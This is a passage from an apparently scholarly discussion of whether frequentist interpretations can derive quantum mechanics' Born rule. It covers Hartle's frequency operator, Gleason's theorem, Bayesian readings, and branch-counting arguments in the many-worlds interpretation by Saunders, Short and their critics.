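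Another defect of Hartle's version of F∞ is that he defined it to give zero for any state outside the space generated by collections of identical copies. The sequence ududud… lies outside that space, so the operator gives it a frequency of 0, although half of its electrons are up. The defect is easy to repair, since applying F to longer and longer stretches of the sequence gives frequencies that converge to 1/2.

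### Squares or fourth powers?

In 1995 Sam Gutmann defined F∞ differently, by giving weights to sets of endless sequences of results. Sequences that begin with "up" get weight |a|², those that begin with two ups get |a|⁴, and so on. By the strong law of large numbers, the sequences with a limiting frequency of |a|² have a total weight of 1, so under his definition Ψ∞ is an eigenstate of F∞ with eigenvalue |a|². He took his weights from the Born rule, which was reasonable because he wasn't trying to derive it.

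Someone who does want to derive it has to justify the weights. Caves and Schack show that others would work too. Suppose the weight of "up" on each measurement is

|a|⁴/(|a|⁴ + |b|⁴),

which is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, when the Born value is 0.8. The strong law applies as before, and Ψ∞ becomes an eigenstate with eigenvalue 0.94. The two operators agree about every sequence of definite results, because both rules give 1 for u and 0 for d. So we can get almost any frequency we like by choosing the weights, just as the law of large numbers for coins returns whatever probability we put into it.

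Only the squares give the operator that Hartle reached as a limit. But his limit measures closeness by squared length, so using it to defend the squares assumes that they are the right measure.

### Gleason's theorem

There is a good argument for squares, but it doesn't need infinitely many copies. It starts from measurements with at least three possible results. Suppose a system's state is half A and half B by squared size, and we measure whether it is in state A, B or a third state C. The fourth-power rule gives A a value of

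(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/4 + 0) = 1/2.

Now suppose we replace B and C by two other perpendicular states, each an equal mixture of the two. The squared sizes become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the same rule gives A a value of

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 2/3.

The probability this rule gives A depends on the measurement's other possible outcomes, even though A itself is the same. Physicists call such a rule contextual. The Born rule gives A a probability of 1/2 in both cases.

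In 1957 Andrew Gleason proved that squares are the only way to avoid this. He considered systems with at least three independent states, and assumed that the value of each result is never negative and doesn't depend on the alternatives, and that the values in every complete measurement add up to 1. The values must then follow the Born rule for some state. Zhang (2026) notes in *Summing to Uncertainty* that the theorem doesn't cover systems with only two independent states, such as the spin of one electron. Paul Busch extended the result to these systems in 2003 by considering a wider class of measurements, but he had to assume that values add up for those measurements as well.

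Caves and Schack accept that a frequentist could fix the weights by assuming that limiting frequencies aren't contextual. But the weights apply to individual electrons, and it is hard to see what the weight of "up" for the seventh electron could be other than its probability. Gleason's theorem then gives the Born rule for that electron directly, without needing the infinite collection. This seems to me their most damaging criticism. Frequentists can still believe the Born rule, but they lose their special way of deriving it.

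### The first million electrons

Even if we could show without disputable assumptions that Ψ∞ is an eigenstate of F∞ with eigenvalue 0.8, we would still need to connect that result to an actual experiment. Suppose we replace the first million electrons with electrons in the state d, which are certain to give "down". The new infinite state is also an eigenstate of F∞ with eigenvalue 0.8, because changing a finite number of electrons doesn't affect the limit. We therefore can't use the eigenvalue to predict the first million measurements. We do expect different results from a million electrons in the state ψ than from a million in the state d, but only because we apply the Born rule.

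The same difficulty affected coins, and quantum theory also has a counterpart of von Mises's requirement of disorder. In unpublished work that Caves and Schack mention, Sidney Coleman and Andrew Lesniewski defined an observable that has the value 1 when a sequence of results is random in Martin-Löf's sense. Ψ∞ is an eigenstate of this observable with eigenvalue 1, unless ψ is u or d. The rule of definite outcomes would then make the whole sequence certain to be disordered and to have the right frequency, but it would still imply nothing about the first million results.

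Caves and Schack also question whether the rule of definite outcomes holds for infinite collections. In standard quantum theory, the frequency of "up" in an endless series has the limit 0.8 with probability 1, which, as with coins, is weaker than certainty. If Hartle's followers insist on certainty, they assume more than the Born rule implies, although they had hoped to assume less. No finite series of measurements could test this extra assumption.

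### Replies from frequentists

Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann had seen some of these problems earlier. In *How probability arises in quantum mechanics* (1989), they agreed that the finite theorem does not settle the infinite case, and tried to derive the weights from the geometry of states. They defined an idealised state for each endless sequence of ups and downs. These states have no finite length, rather like the states in which a particle has an exact position, but we can still write Ψ∞ as an integral over them. The integral needs weights, and only the squares preserve the lengths of arrows and the angles between them.

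Caves and Schack do not dispute that result, but they object that the idealised states lie outside the space of possible states, so nobody is obliged to use them to define a frequency. This objection may be a little harsh, since physicists routinely use exact positions in the same way. But physicists interpret the resulting weights using the Born rule, which this derivation is meant to do without. Farhi and his colleagues showed that squares fit the geometry of the theory uniquely well, but did not show that experimental results must follow that geometry.

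Wada (2007), in *Derivation of the Quantum Probability Rule without the Frequency Operator*, avoids the ambiguity of F∞ by not using it. He replaces the rule of definite outcomes with a new postulate. Suppose we divide a state into parts with different values of some quantity. The quantity has the value q if, for every tolerance above zero, the parts whose values differ from q by more than that tolerance have a total squared size of zero. For infinitely many electrons, each in the state ψ, this gives a frequency of |a|².

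The postulate is clear and does not contain the word "probability", but it assumes that parts of zero squared size never occur, which resembles Cournot's principle for events of probability zero. Wada also admits that his argument gives no specific prediction for, say, 100 measurements. He proposes imagining endlessly many batches of 100. If q is 0.8, then exactly 80 ups occur in about 10% of the batches, and 50 or fewer in about 2 out of every 100 billion. He thinks a physicist who got 50 ups should feel uncomfortable because such batches are so rare. But as with von Mises's blocks, the limit for endlessly many batches does not constrain the one batch the physicist measured.

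Landsman agrees with several of the criticisms and adds one of his own. Many specialists reject the rule of definite outcomes, at least as the only way for a quantity to have a value, because they blame it for the puzzle of why measurements have single results. He also points out that Hartle's argument doesn't match what physicists do. They measure electrons one by one, which leaves each one in the state u or d, so the collection is no longer in the state Ψ∞. To use that state's eigenvalue, they would have to measure the frequency directly, without learning about any single electron.

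Landsman's own derivation starts from Niels Bohr's view that physicists must describe their evidence in the language of classical physics. An electron's vertical and horizontal spin can't both have definite values, because the order in which we apply their operators makes a difference. If we average each over N electrons, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the limit it disappears, and the averages have definite values at the same time, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. The frequency of "up" is such an average, and in the state ψ its value is |a|². Landsman therefore needs only the ordinary assumption that classical quantities have definite values in a classical state.

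This approach elegantly avoids the disputed rule and explains why counting results doesn't disturb the frequency. However, Landsman calculates the limiting average with the formula physicists normally use for the average result of a quantum measurement. He treats the formula as a mathematical link between the finite collections and the classical limit, but a sceptic could still ask why that link gives the value experimenters find. He also accepts that on this view the Born rule implies nothing about a single measurement. Like von Mises, he gets a consistent theory of frequencies by not applying it to individual cases.

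### Copies in an infinite universe

All these derivations use infinitely many electrons, which nobody will ever prepare. In *Born in an Infinite Universe*, Aguirre and Tegmark (2010) propose that the copies really exist. In many versions of inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, space is infinite and has the same statistical properties everywhere. If a region of limited size and energy can be in only finitely many distinguishable states, every experiment has infinitely many duplicates. They estimate, conservatively in their view, that the nearest copy of our observable universe is at most 10 to the power 10¹¹⁵ metres away.

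They first consider a region with only finitely many copies. A physicist who is about to measure an electron does not know which of the identical physicists in the region she is. Don Page had argued that in such a case the Born rule alone can't give the probability that she will see "up", because no single operator represents "the electron in front of me". Aguirre and Tegmark add the chance of being each copy. With three copies, the table above gives a squared size of 0.384 to the part in which two electrons are up, and in that part she has two chances in three of being a physicist who sees "up". Adding up all the cases gives

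0.512 × 1 + 0.384 × 2/3 + 0.096 × 1/3 = 0.8.

For finitely many copies, probability has two sources, the Born rule and the physicist's ignorance of where she is. Aguirre and Tegmark argue that the Born rule becomes unnecessary in an infinite universe. They define a "confusion operator", which picks out the part of the state in which the frequency differs from the Born value by more than a tolerance ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, the squared size of this part shrinks rapidly as the number of copies grows, and for infinitely many it is zero. If we discard that part, 80% of the physicists see "up" in everything that remains, and each physicist is uncertain only about which of them she is.

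They also conclude that it makes no difference whether a measurement leaves only one of the remaining parts or all of them in existence, since the parts all have the same statistics, so no observer could tell them apart.

This proposal answers one of the oldest complaints about hypothetical frequentism, because the endless series now actually exists. It also guides expectations better than a limit alone. A run of a million downs is possible but rare among the copies, so a physicist who might be any of the copies has some reason not to expect it. Tosh gave the same sort of reason for using the frequency among duplicate pasts, although his finite frequentism failed if there were infinitely many duplicates.

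But the physicist can't give infinitely many copies equal probabilities, just as an infinite lottery can't give its tickets equal chances. She can instead consider larger and larger spheres around her and use the limit of the share of copies inside them that see "up". In a statistically uniform universe, that limit doesn't depend on where the spheres are centred, which is an advantage over the example of the scattered radium atoms. She still has to assume that her credence should match the limit.

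Discarding the confusing part is more questionable. Aguirre and Tegmark openly assume that two states are the same if they differ only by something of size zero. This is unobjectionable as geometry, but, as they acknowledge, each individual term in the infinite state also has size zero, so we have to group the terms before deciding what to discard. The Born rule's squares give size 1 to the group with a frequency near 0.8, whereas the fourth-power rule gives size 1 to the group with a frequency near 0.94, so we would discard the first group. An infinite universe provides real copies to count, but it doesn't determine which parts of the quantum state to leave out of the count. The proposal also depends on cosmology that may turn out to be wrong, whereas the Born rule works in laboratories whatever the size of the universe.

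### Mixed sources

In March 2026, Zhang examined five derivations of the Born rule and concluded that each either assumes additivity or goes wrong without it. Additivity here means that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. For Hartle's derivation, one of the five, Zhang lists four assumptions: states are vectors, operators represent observables, a measurement gives a real number (here a frequency), and the frequency of a result depends only on the state and that result, not on the alternatives. Zhang leaves out the rule of definite outcomes, on the ground that Ψ∞ was not one of the frequency operator's original eigenstates. This omission is strange, because Hartle stated the rule explicitly and needed it to get from an eigenvalue to a prediction, and both his critics and his defenders treat it as the main assumption.

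The new objection concerns mixed states, which physicists use when a source doesn't always prepare the same state. Suppose a source randomly produces electrons whose Born value for "up" is 0.8 half the time and 0.2 the other half. About half of the measurements should give "up". But an endless series from this source is not a series of identical copies, and Hartle's operator gives zero for anything outside the space that identical copies generate. The frequencies of "up" and "down" would then both be 0. Hartle had remarked in a note that his argument extends straightforwardly to mixtures. Zhang shows that it doesn't under Hartle's definition, and proposes adding the assumption that the frequency for a mixture is the weighted sum of the frequencies for its ingredients, which here gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

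The contradiction is real, but it comes from the same arbitrary zero that gave the wrong answer for ududud…. If we apply F to longer and longer stretches of a series in which the two kinds of electron alternate, the limit is 0.5, without a new assumption. A random source is harder to handle, because it might produce electrons of the first kind forever. We can say that it will probably produce the two kinds equally often, but that puts a probability into the derivation. So Zhang seems right that Hartle's argument can't cover random sources without some probabilistic assumption, even if the argument for identical copies holds.

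### Quantum states as degrees of belief

Caves and Schack conclude more generally that we can derive facts about frequencies from probabilities but not the other way round. They prefer the Bayesian view, on which the 0.8 is somebody's degree of belief about a single measurement. Since a quantum state is largely a device for calculating such probabilities, it is natural to regard the state too as an expression of somebody's beliefs.

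Hartle had already gone some way in this direction. In the same paper he argued that a state summarises an observer's information and is not an objective property of a single system, because no measurement on one electron can reveal its state to someone who doesn't know how it was prepared. He used this to explain a puzzle due to Eugene Wigner, in which a physicist measures an electron and sees "up", but hasn't yet told her friend. She now describes the electron by u, while he describes the electron and the physicist together by a state that includes both possible results. At least one of them would be wrong if states were properties of things, but both can be right if each state summarises what that person knows. The state the friend assigns changes when he hears the result because he has learned something. In a note added when the paper was reposted in 2019, Hartle wrote that people still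 cite it both for its derivation of frequencies and in accounts of quantum Bayesianism.

On the Bayesian reading, the Born rule does not need an infinite collection of copies. Gleason's theorem can be applied to a person's credences. If her credence in a result never depends on which other results the measurement could have, and her credences in the results of each complete measurement add up to 1, then the Born rule gives all of her credences for some quantum state. Coherence alone does not require the first condition, so the theorem doesn't prove that every rational person must follow the Born rule, but the condition is reasonable for someone who accepts the rest of quantum theory.

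A quantum version of de Finetti's theorem, which Erling Størmer proved in 1969 and Landsman uses in his own work, connects a physicist's beliefs to frequencies. If she assigns an infinite collection of electrons a state that doesn't depend on their order, that state can be written in exactly one way as a mixture of states in which all the electrons are identical copies. She can therefore reason as if every electron were in the same unknown state, without believing that such a state exists apart from anyone's opinions. Suppose she gives equal credence to a state with a Born value of 0.8 for up and one with a value of 0.2. After 8 ups in 10 measurements, the first is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as credible as the second, and she will expect later frequencies near 0.8.

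This avoids the problems of Hartle's programme, since a finite record can change her credences although it can't determine a limit. But it brings back de Finetti's difficulty with eccentric priors. Suppose another physicist is certain that every electron from the same source is in the state d. Using the Born rule, he predicts "down" with certainty each time, but about four measurements in five give "up". Most physicists would say that he had the state wrong. But if states only express beliefs, his state doesn't misdescribe any property of the electrons, and nothing about them explains why "up" occurs about four times in five.

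## Counting branches in the many-worlds interpretation

If a quantum state only expresses somebody's beliefs, it cannot explain why "up" occurs about four times in five. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed instead that the quantum state completely describes the world, including the people who do experiments. His proposal became the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs. A frequentist then has something to count without imagining further trials.

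### Every result occurs

Textbooks give two rules for how a quantum state changes. Until a measurement, the state follows the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic. During a measurement, it jumps at random to one of the possible results, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Tomaz, Mattos and Barbatti (2025), in *The Quantum Measurement Problem*, point out that the standard theory doesn't define a measurement, so it is unclear when the second rule replaces the first.

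Everett dropped the second rule. Suppose a physicist measures an electron whose Born value for "up" is 0.8. By the Schrödinger equation alone, the electron and the physicist end up in the combined state

√0.8 (electron up, physicist sees "up") + √0.2 (electron down, physicist sees "down").

The equation never removes either term. Everett concluded that both are real, and his followers call each one a branch. Neither physicist notices the other because the difference between the branches quickly spreads to the surrounding air and light. This process, called decoherence, leaves the branches with practically no effect on each other. In an ammonia molecule, for example, the nitrogen atom can sit on either side of the three hydrogen atoms, or the molecule can be in a superposition (a sum) of the two arrangements. Tomaz and colleagues estimate that in ammonia gas at room temperature and pressure,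 the surroundings hide the superposition within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

It is now hard to see what the 0.8 could mean, because the physicist knows beforehand that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". *Reformulating Bell's Theorem* (2020) raises this difficulty with a Born value of 0.7. Alice, the experimenter, should apparently be certain that she will have a successor who sees "up", so it is unclear what the 0.7 is a probability of. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, calls this the incoherence problem and distinguishes it from the quantitative problem of explaining why the probabilities should be the squared sizes rather than other numbers.

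*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) adds the Born rule to the theory as a postulate and treats it as compatible with the existence of all the later observers. A frequentist would rather find the 0.8 by counting.

### Why simple counting fails

The obvious rule is to count every sequence of results once. A series of 1,000 measurements produces 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, from all "up" to all "down". That number doesn't depend on the Born value, as long as neither result has size zero. The squared sizes do depend on it, and the two ways of measuring "most" disagree almost completely:

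| Frequency of "up" | Share of the sequences | Share of the squared size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | more than 99.8% | less than 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | less than 10⁻⁵⁸ | about 99.99% |

If every branch counts equally, nearly all the physicists should find "up" about half the time. Real physicists who measure such electrons find "up" about 80% of the time, so if counting branches equally gave the probabilities, the experiments would be overwhelming evidence against the many-worlds interpretation.

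The rule also contradicts itself. We can apply an argument from Short (2021), *Probability in many-worlds theories*, to the physicist and her electron. After one measurement there are two branches, so "down" has a probability of 1/2. Suppose she then measures a second electron in the "up" branch only. There are now three branches, so the probability of "down" falls to 1/3, although nothing has happened in the "down" branch.

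Even the number of branches is unclear. Decoherence separates states that differ in the positions of large numbers of molecules, and the more finely we describe those positions, the more branches we get. If the description becomes too fine, the branches start to interfere again, but there is no exact point where this begins. The philosopher David Wallace concludes that branching has no natural "grain".

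### Leaving out the small branches

Everett called the branches whose frequencies are far from the Born value "maverick worlds". He and the physicist Bryce DeWitt hoped to dismiss them because their total size shrinks to zero as the number of measurements grows without limit. Their argument uses the same mathematics as Hartle's frequency operator, and the maverick branches still exist after any finite number of measurements.

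Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, explain why ignoring a branch of tiny size is different from ignoring the small quantities that physicists often neglect. When an astronomer treats a slightly flattened planet as a perfect sphere, she can use Newton's theory to predict what she would observe with and without the simplification, and check that the difference is small. To do the same for a branch of tiny size, we would need to know how its size relates to what anyone observes. The Born rule gives that relation, but it is the rule Everett wanted to derive.

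Buniy, Hsu and Zee, in *Discreteness and the origin of probability in quantum mechanics*, look for a physical reason to discard the mavericks. They suggest that quantum states do not vary continuously. Many physicists suspect that distances below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, have no meaning. If so, nobody could turn a ten-centimetre magnet by less than about 10⁻³⁴ radians, because no part of it would move by as much as the Planck length. Two spin states that differ by less than some tiny amount ε might then be the same state. For N electrons, the corresponding limit is √N × ε, and Buniy and colleagues propose that components shorter than this vanish from the state, much as a computer rounds very small numbers to zero.

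In their example ε is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a branch contains 10¹⁶⁰ quantum results. If all of those results came from measurements with a Born value of 0.8 for "up", the frequency of "up" in every remaining branch would be within 10⁻⁷⁹ of 0.8. Simple counting then works quite well, because nearly all sequences with 80% ups overall also have close to 80% ups in any particular set of 1,000 results, which is all that an experimenter would see.

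This gives Everett the kind of reason he needed, one that doesn't mention probability. But it depends on how we group the branches before discarding any. For 1,000 measurements and the same ε, the limit on squared size is 10⁻¹⁹⁷. A single sequence with 800 ups has a squared size of about 10⁻²¹⁷, so it would be discarded, while the sequence with 1,000 ups, at about 10⁻⁹⁷, would be kept. Buniy and colleagues avoid this by adding together all the branches with unusual frequencies and comparing only their total with the limit. It is hard to see a physical reason for adding them up that way.

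Their case for discreteness is also open to doubt. *Does Probability become Fuzzy in Small Regions of Spacetime?* (2007) describes an astronaut who tries to determine an unknown probability by repeated trials, and shows that their argument applies equally to an electron and to a loaded coin. This suggests they may have found a limit on how precisely anyone can measure a probability. Such a limit would not be a reason for parts of the quantum state to disappear.

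### Components of equal size

Another way to make counting work is to add worlds. *On Hydrodynamic Formulations of Quantum Mechanics and the Problem of Sparse Ontology* (2026) describes a theory with a finite number of worlds, many of which can share a branch. The fraction of worlds that enter each branch agrees with the Born rule, so we can count worlds instead of branches. The philosopher Simon Saunders gets a similar result without adding anything to the quantum state.

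*Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* (Saunders, 2024) starts from the way nineteenth-century physicists counted the states of a gas. Ludwig Boltzmann divided the possible arrangements of the molecules into cells of equal volume. J. Willard Gibbs imagined a large collection of gases in which some arrangements are more common than others. His approach suggests dividing the arrangements into cells that each contain an equal share of the collection. Either method could be adapted to quantum mechanics, but they give different results.

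Boltzmann's method fails because the probability it gives depends on how we draw the cells. Suppose we divide a map of all the possible arrangements of a measuring device into three cells of equal area, one for "up" and two for "down". If the quantum state is nonzero in each cell, "up" has a probability of 1/3. Now we redraw the boundary between the two "down" cells, keeping their areas equal, so that the whole "down" part of the state falls into one of them. The other cell is empty and doesn't count, so the probability of "up" becomes 1/2, even though the state and the result are the same.

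Saunders therefore follows Gibbs and divides the state into perpendicular components of equal size. Take the electron with a Born value of 0.8. The "up" part of the combined state has a squared size of 0.8 and the "down" part 0.2. We can write the "up" part as a sum of four components, each with a squared size of 0.2:

state = up₁ + up₂ + up₃ + up₄ + down.

The four "up" components differ in details such as the exact positions of molecules in the apparatus. The electron's spin alone would not allow this division, since it has only two independent states. The squared sizes of the four components add to 0.8 by Pythagoras's theorem. All five components now have the same size, and four of them contain the result "up", so its probability is 4/5.

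We could instead divide the state into ten equal components, eight of them "up", or into fifty, forty of them "up". There is no correct number of components, but the fraction that are "up" is always the same, because it must equal the squared size of the "up" part divided by that of the whole state. This answers Tosh's reason for avoiding many worlds as a source of copies, which was that the number of worlds depends on how one divides them.

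For two measurements there are 5 × 5 = 25 equal components, of which 16 contain two ups, 8 contain one and 1 contains none. After 1,000 measurements there are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ equal components, and in about 99.99% of them the frequency of "up" is between 0.75 and 0.85. Counting components now gives the same proportions as the squared sizes in the table above.

### Why equal sizes should have equal probabilities

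So far, equal size is just a rule that gives the right answer. Saunders, in *Physical Probability and Locality in No-Collapse Quantum Theory*, tries to justify it with four postulates about physical probability, by which he means chance and not credence:

1. Events form a set in which we can combine them with "or" and "not".
2. The probability of an event depends only on the physical state at that moment and on the set of events we are considering.
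3. Probabilities obey Kolmogorov's three basic axioms.
4. The probability of an event can change only if there is a physical change in that event.

The fourth postulate, which Saunders calls locality, is new. In quantum mechanics, he takes it to mean that a process that doesn't affect one component of the state doesn't change that component's probability. Credences don't obey locality. Suppose somebody puts a five-dollar bill into one of two envelopes, then sends one envelope to Alice and the other to Bob, who lives far away from her. When Alice opens hers and finds the bill, our credence that Bob has it drops from 1/2 to 0, although nothing has happened to his envelope. Saunders argues that a physical probability should not jump in this way if physical influences travel only from place to place.

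Let a and b be two components of equal size, with unknown probabilities p and q, and let c be a state of the same size that is not yet in use. We exchange a and b in three steps, moving one component at a time:

| Step | Component with probability p | Component with probability q |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | a | b |
| Move a to c | c | b |
| Move b to a | c | a |
| Move c to b | b | a |

Each step leaves the other components unchanged, so by the fourth postulate they keep their probabilities. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so the component that moved keeps its probability too. At the end, b therefore has the probability p that a had at the start. But the final state, a plus b plus the rest, is the same as the initial state, so by the second postulate b still has its original probability q. Hence p = q.

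The proof works only for components of equal length. The Schrödinger equation never changes a component's length, so if a were longer than b, the exchange would put a longer component where the shorter one had been, and the final state would differ from the initial one.

This argument doesn't by itself give "up" a probability of 0.8. We could instead list only two components, "up" and "down", and give each a probability of 1/2. This assignment also satisfies the postulates as Saunders writes them in symbols, because the processes he considers never change the number of components on the list. To exclude it, he needs the further idea that we find a probability by counting components we already know to be equally probable. The postulates guarantee equal probabilities for the five equal components but not for the unequal pair. He can add that simple counting gives "up" a probability of 1/2 with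 the two-component list and 4/5 with the five-component list, whereas every division into equal components gives 4/5.

### What this does for finite frequentism

Saunders calls his view finite frequentism, and it avoids several of Hájek's objections. The reference class is the set of components that a single measurement produces. An electron measured once and then destroyed can therefore have a 0.8 probability of being "up", without further trials, real or imaginary. We can use any division into equal components as the class, because all such divisions give the same probability.

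Chance can also explain observed frequencies again, because the chance is a fraction of the components in one trial, while the frequency is the number of ups that one physicist records over many trials. If the chance is 0.8 on each of 1,000 trials, the great majority of the final components contain records of about 800 ups. Some contain misleading records with 600, as an account of chance should allow. Saunders answers "Guilty as charged" to Hájek's further complaint that finite frequentists need a surprisingly large number of things to exist.

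But Saunders gives up the main attraction of counting, as Tosh did. A physicist sees only one result per trial, so she can never count the components and has to estimate the chance from repeated measurements. He points out that slight differences between trials now affect only the measurement of a chance, not its definition, but a propensity theorist could say the same.

### Irrational values

The Born value for the tilted electron, about 0.85355, is irrational, so it can't equal a fraction of finitely many components. If we divide the electron's state into 1,000 equal components, the "up" part amounts to about 853.55 of them. We can choose the division so that 853 components are wholly "up" and 146 are wholly "down", but the last one has to contain some of each. Saunders then assigns "up" a probability interval instead of a single number, from 0.853, which leaves out the mixed component,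 to 0.854, which includes it.

If m of n components are wholly "up" and r are mixed, the interval runs from m/n to (m + r)/n. Saunders proves that the Born value always lies inside it, so the intervals from different divisions always overlap. In a real apparatus, n can be roughly as large as the number of molecules, which makes the intervals far too narrow for any experiment to detect.

In the 2024 paper he treats the intervals as the probabilities and denies that the exact Born values are probabilities. In the later paper he lets the number of components grow without limit, and the intervals shrink to the Born value. This limit is much less troublesome than von Mises's, because it involves finer and finer divisions of a state that already exists rather than tosses that nobody will make. Each finite division also restricts the limit. If one component in 1,000 is mixed, the limit must lie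 within a range of 0.001, but the first 1,000 tosses of a coin leave every limit from 0 to 1 possible.

However, very small components interfere with one another, so they no longer behave as separate worlds. Saunders therefore cannot have both exact irrational probabilities and components that count as worlds.

### Short's axioms

Short reaches the Born rule by a similar route, and Saunders acknowledges that his own proof resembles Short's. Short starts with a fixed list of possible worlds, each with an amplitude, and assumes three things about their probabilities:

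1. They depend only on the present state, not on its history.
2. A world with zero amplitude has zero probability.
3. If the worlds fall into groups that a process changes separately, each group keeps its total probability.

Short also uses a three-step exchange of worlds to prove that worlds with equal amplitudes are equally probable. For 0.8 and 0.2, he then considers a process that splits the "up" world into four, each with the same amplitude as the "down" world. Each of the five worlds has probability 1/5. By the third axiom, the single "up" world had the same probability before the split as the four "up" worlds have together, which is 4/5. Short therefore uses the axiom for the step that Saunders takes by counting.

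For an irrational value, Short splits each world into many worlds of equal amplitude and one smaller remainder. He proves that a world with a smaller amplitude can't be more probable than one with a larger amplitude. The remainders' probability therefore shrinks toward zero as the division becomes finer, and the Born value follows in the limit.

The third axiom also excludes the fourth-power rule that Caves and Schack used against Hartle. That rule gives "down" a probability of 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06, when there is one "up" world. After "up" splits into four, all five worlds have the same amplitude and "down" has a probability of 0.2, although the "down" world has not changed.

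Short also applies the axioms to other theories, including one in which worlds can be counted literally. Its state consists of a whole number of copies of each world, and a process can turn one copy into several. No probabilities satisfy the axioms in this theory, for the same reason that simple counting contradicts itself. Quantum mechanics avoids the problem because a component splits into smaller pieces instead of more copies of the same size.

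Saunders defines probability as a fraction, whereas Short looks for a natural way to pick one world at random and uses it to argue that our own world is typical.

### Where the equal-size rule comes from

Ridley objects that the equal-size rule follows neither from Saunders's frequentism nor from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. Frequentists count things, and counting doesn't require the things to be equal in size. The Schrödinger equation doesn't involve probability.

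Ridley was criticising a version of the theory that Saunders published in 2021. Saunders can now answer that the rule follows from quantum mechanics together with the four postulates. This is an improvement, because the fourth postulate is a general claim about chance and does not mention squared sizes. But the postulate is still an addition to both frequentism and quantum mechanics, so Ridley's objection is logically correct. It is less damaging to the theory, since nobody could derive probabilities from premises that have nothing to do with them.

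Ridley's own account has a similar gap. He defines the probability of a process as the fraction of the available quantum state in which the process occurs, and says a rational observer should match her credence to that fraction. He tries to derive the squared sizes from the physics itself, using a version of quantum theory in which each moment has one part directed forwards in time and one directed backwards. Even if he succeeds, he still has to assume that equal amounts of the state deserve equal credence.

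*Decoherence and Probability* (2024) objects instead that decoherence theory already relies on a probabilistic interpretation, so any derivation of the Born rule from branches is circular. Saunders replies that interference is no more mysterious than two water waves cancelling each other, and that we can understand the size of a component without treating it as a probability. His later proof avoids the objection more simply because it doesn't use decoherence.

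### A fraction without a selection

Adlam and Barandes object, more basically, that a fraction of the branches can never become a probability, because in the many-worlds interpretation all the branches occur and nothing picks one of them. If a jar contains 100 marbles and 43 are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43%, but they deny that this is a probability until somebody picks a marble, because until then there is nothing for it to be a probability of. Even then, 43% is the right probability only if the method of picking doesn't favour one colour.

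They add that symmetry does not help without a selection. A dartboard looks the same however we rotate it, but we should expect darts equally on all sides only if the players throw without favouring a side. They argue that nothing in the many-worlds interpretation corresponds to the throwing. If so, the symmetry between Saunders's five components is a fact about the state that gives the physicist no reason to believe anything in particular.

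Saunders writes in one passage that the components are "all selected", some with the result and some without it. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a process that selects every marble gives none of them a 43% chance. His better reply is that finite frequentists have always meant a fraction by "probability". Venn's proportion of boys among births, for example, doesn't depend on anybody picking a baby. If Adlam and Barandes are right, their argument counts against finite frequentism in general, not just the quantum version.

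That reply explains what the word means but not why a physicist should care about the fraction. Each piece of an iron rod has a fraction of the rod's mass, and those fractions are no guide to what to expect. Saunders gives two reasons for matching credence to the fraction of components. The first is that people have to divide their resources among futures that will all exist, and it is reasonable to give more weight to what happens in more of them. For example, the physicist might insure her apparatus against damage if the result is "down". This leaves her successors in four components slightly poorer and compensates the one in the fifth. Before the measurement, she has the same physical relation to each of the five. The second reason is that David Deutsch and Wallace derived the Born rule from axioms about rational choice, and anyone who accepts those axioms will also match her credences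 to the fractions.

Adlam and Barandes reject both kinds of argument. If someone asks why she should follow the axioms, we would normally answer that she will probably do better if she does. We can't give that answer here because we haven't yet justified using probability, and some of her successors will do well despite breaking every rule of good sense.

Saunders could also appeal to ignorance. After the measurement, but before she looks at the result, the physicist doesn't know which branch she is in, just as the woman in Tosh's example doesn't know which of her counterparts she is. But she can't divide her credence equally among the physicists she might be, because there is no fact about how many there are, only about the ratio of those who will see "up" to those who will see "down". The physicists in the four "up" components will all see the same thing, and another division of the state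 would give eight of them and two who see "down". She has to give equal credence to equal amounts of the quantum state instead, which is close to what Saunders wanted to justify.

### Learning from experience

Adlam and Barandes argue that the many-worlds interpretation also undermines induction. Suppose a physicist has seen 800 ups in 1,000 measurements. In a single world, induction may fail, but the future could resemble the past. In the branching world, every possible series of 1,000 further results occurs on some branch that follows from her record. They conclude that her record gives her no reason to expect one kind of future over another, and that the vast majority of branches lack the regularity that induction needs.

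Saunders has a good answer to the last part. "The vast majority" is true if we count each sequence once, but Adlam and Barandes themselves say that the number of branches is not well defined. If we instead count equal components, most futures are regular, and about 99.99% of the physicist's successors will find between 750 and 850 ups in the next 1,000 measurements.

They can restate the objection without mentioning a majority, by asking why she should expect to be among the 99.99%. The answer also determines whether her first 1,000 results were evidence of anything. If the Born value were 0.5, fewer than one equal component in 10⁵⁸ would contain 750 ups or more. If her credence should follow such fractions, her 800 ups are overwhelming evidence against 0.5. If it doesn't have to, she can't use them to choose between 0.5 and 0.8, because whichever value is right, someone was certain to see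 exactly what she saw.
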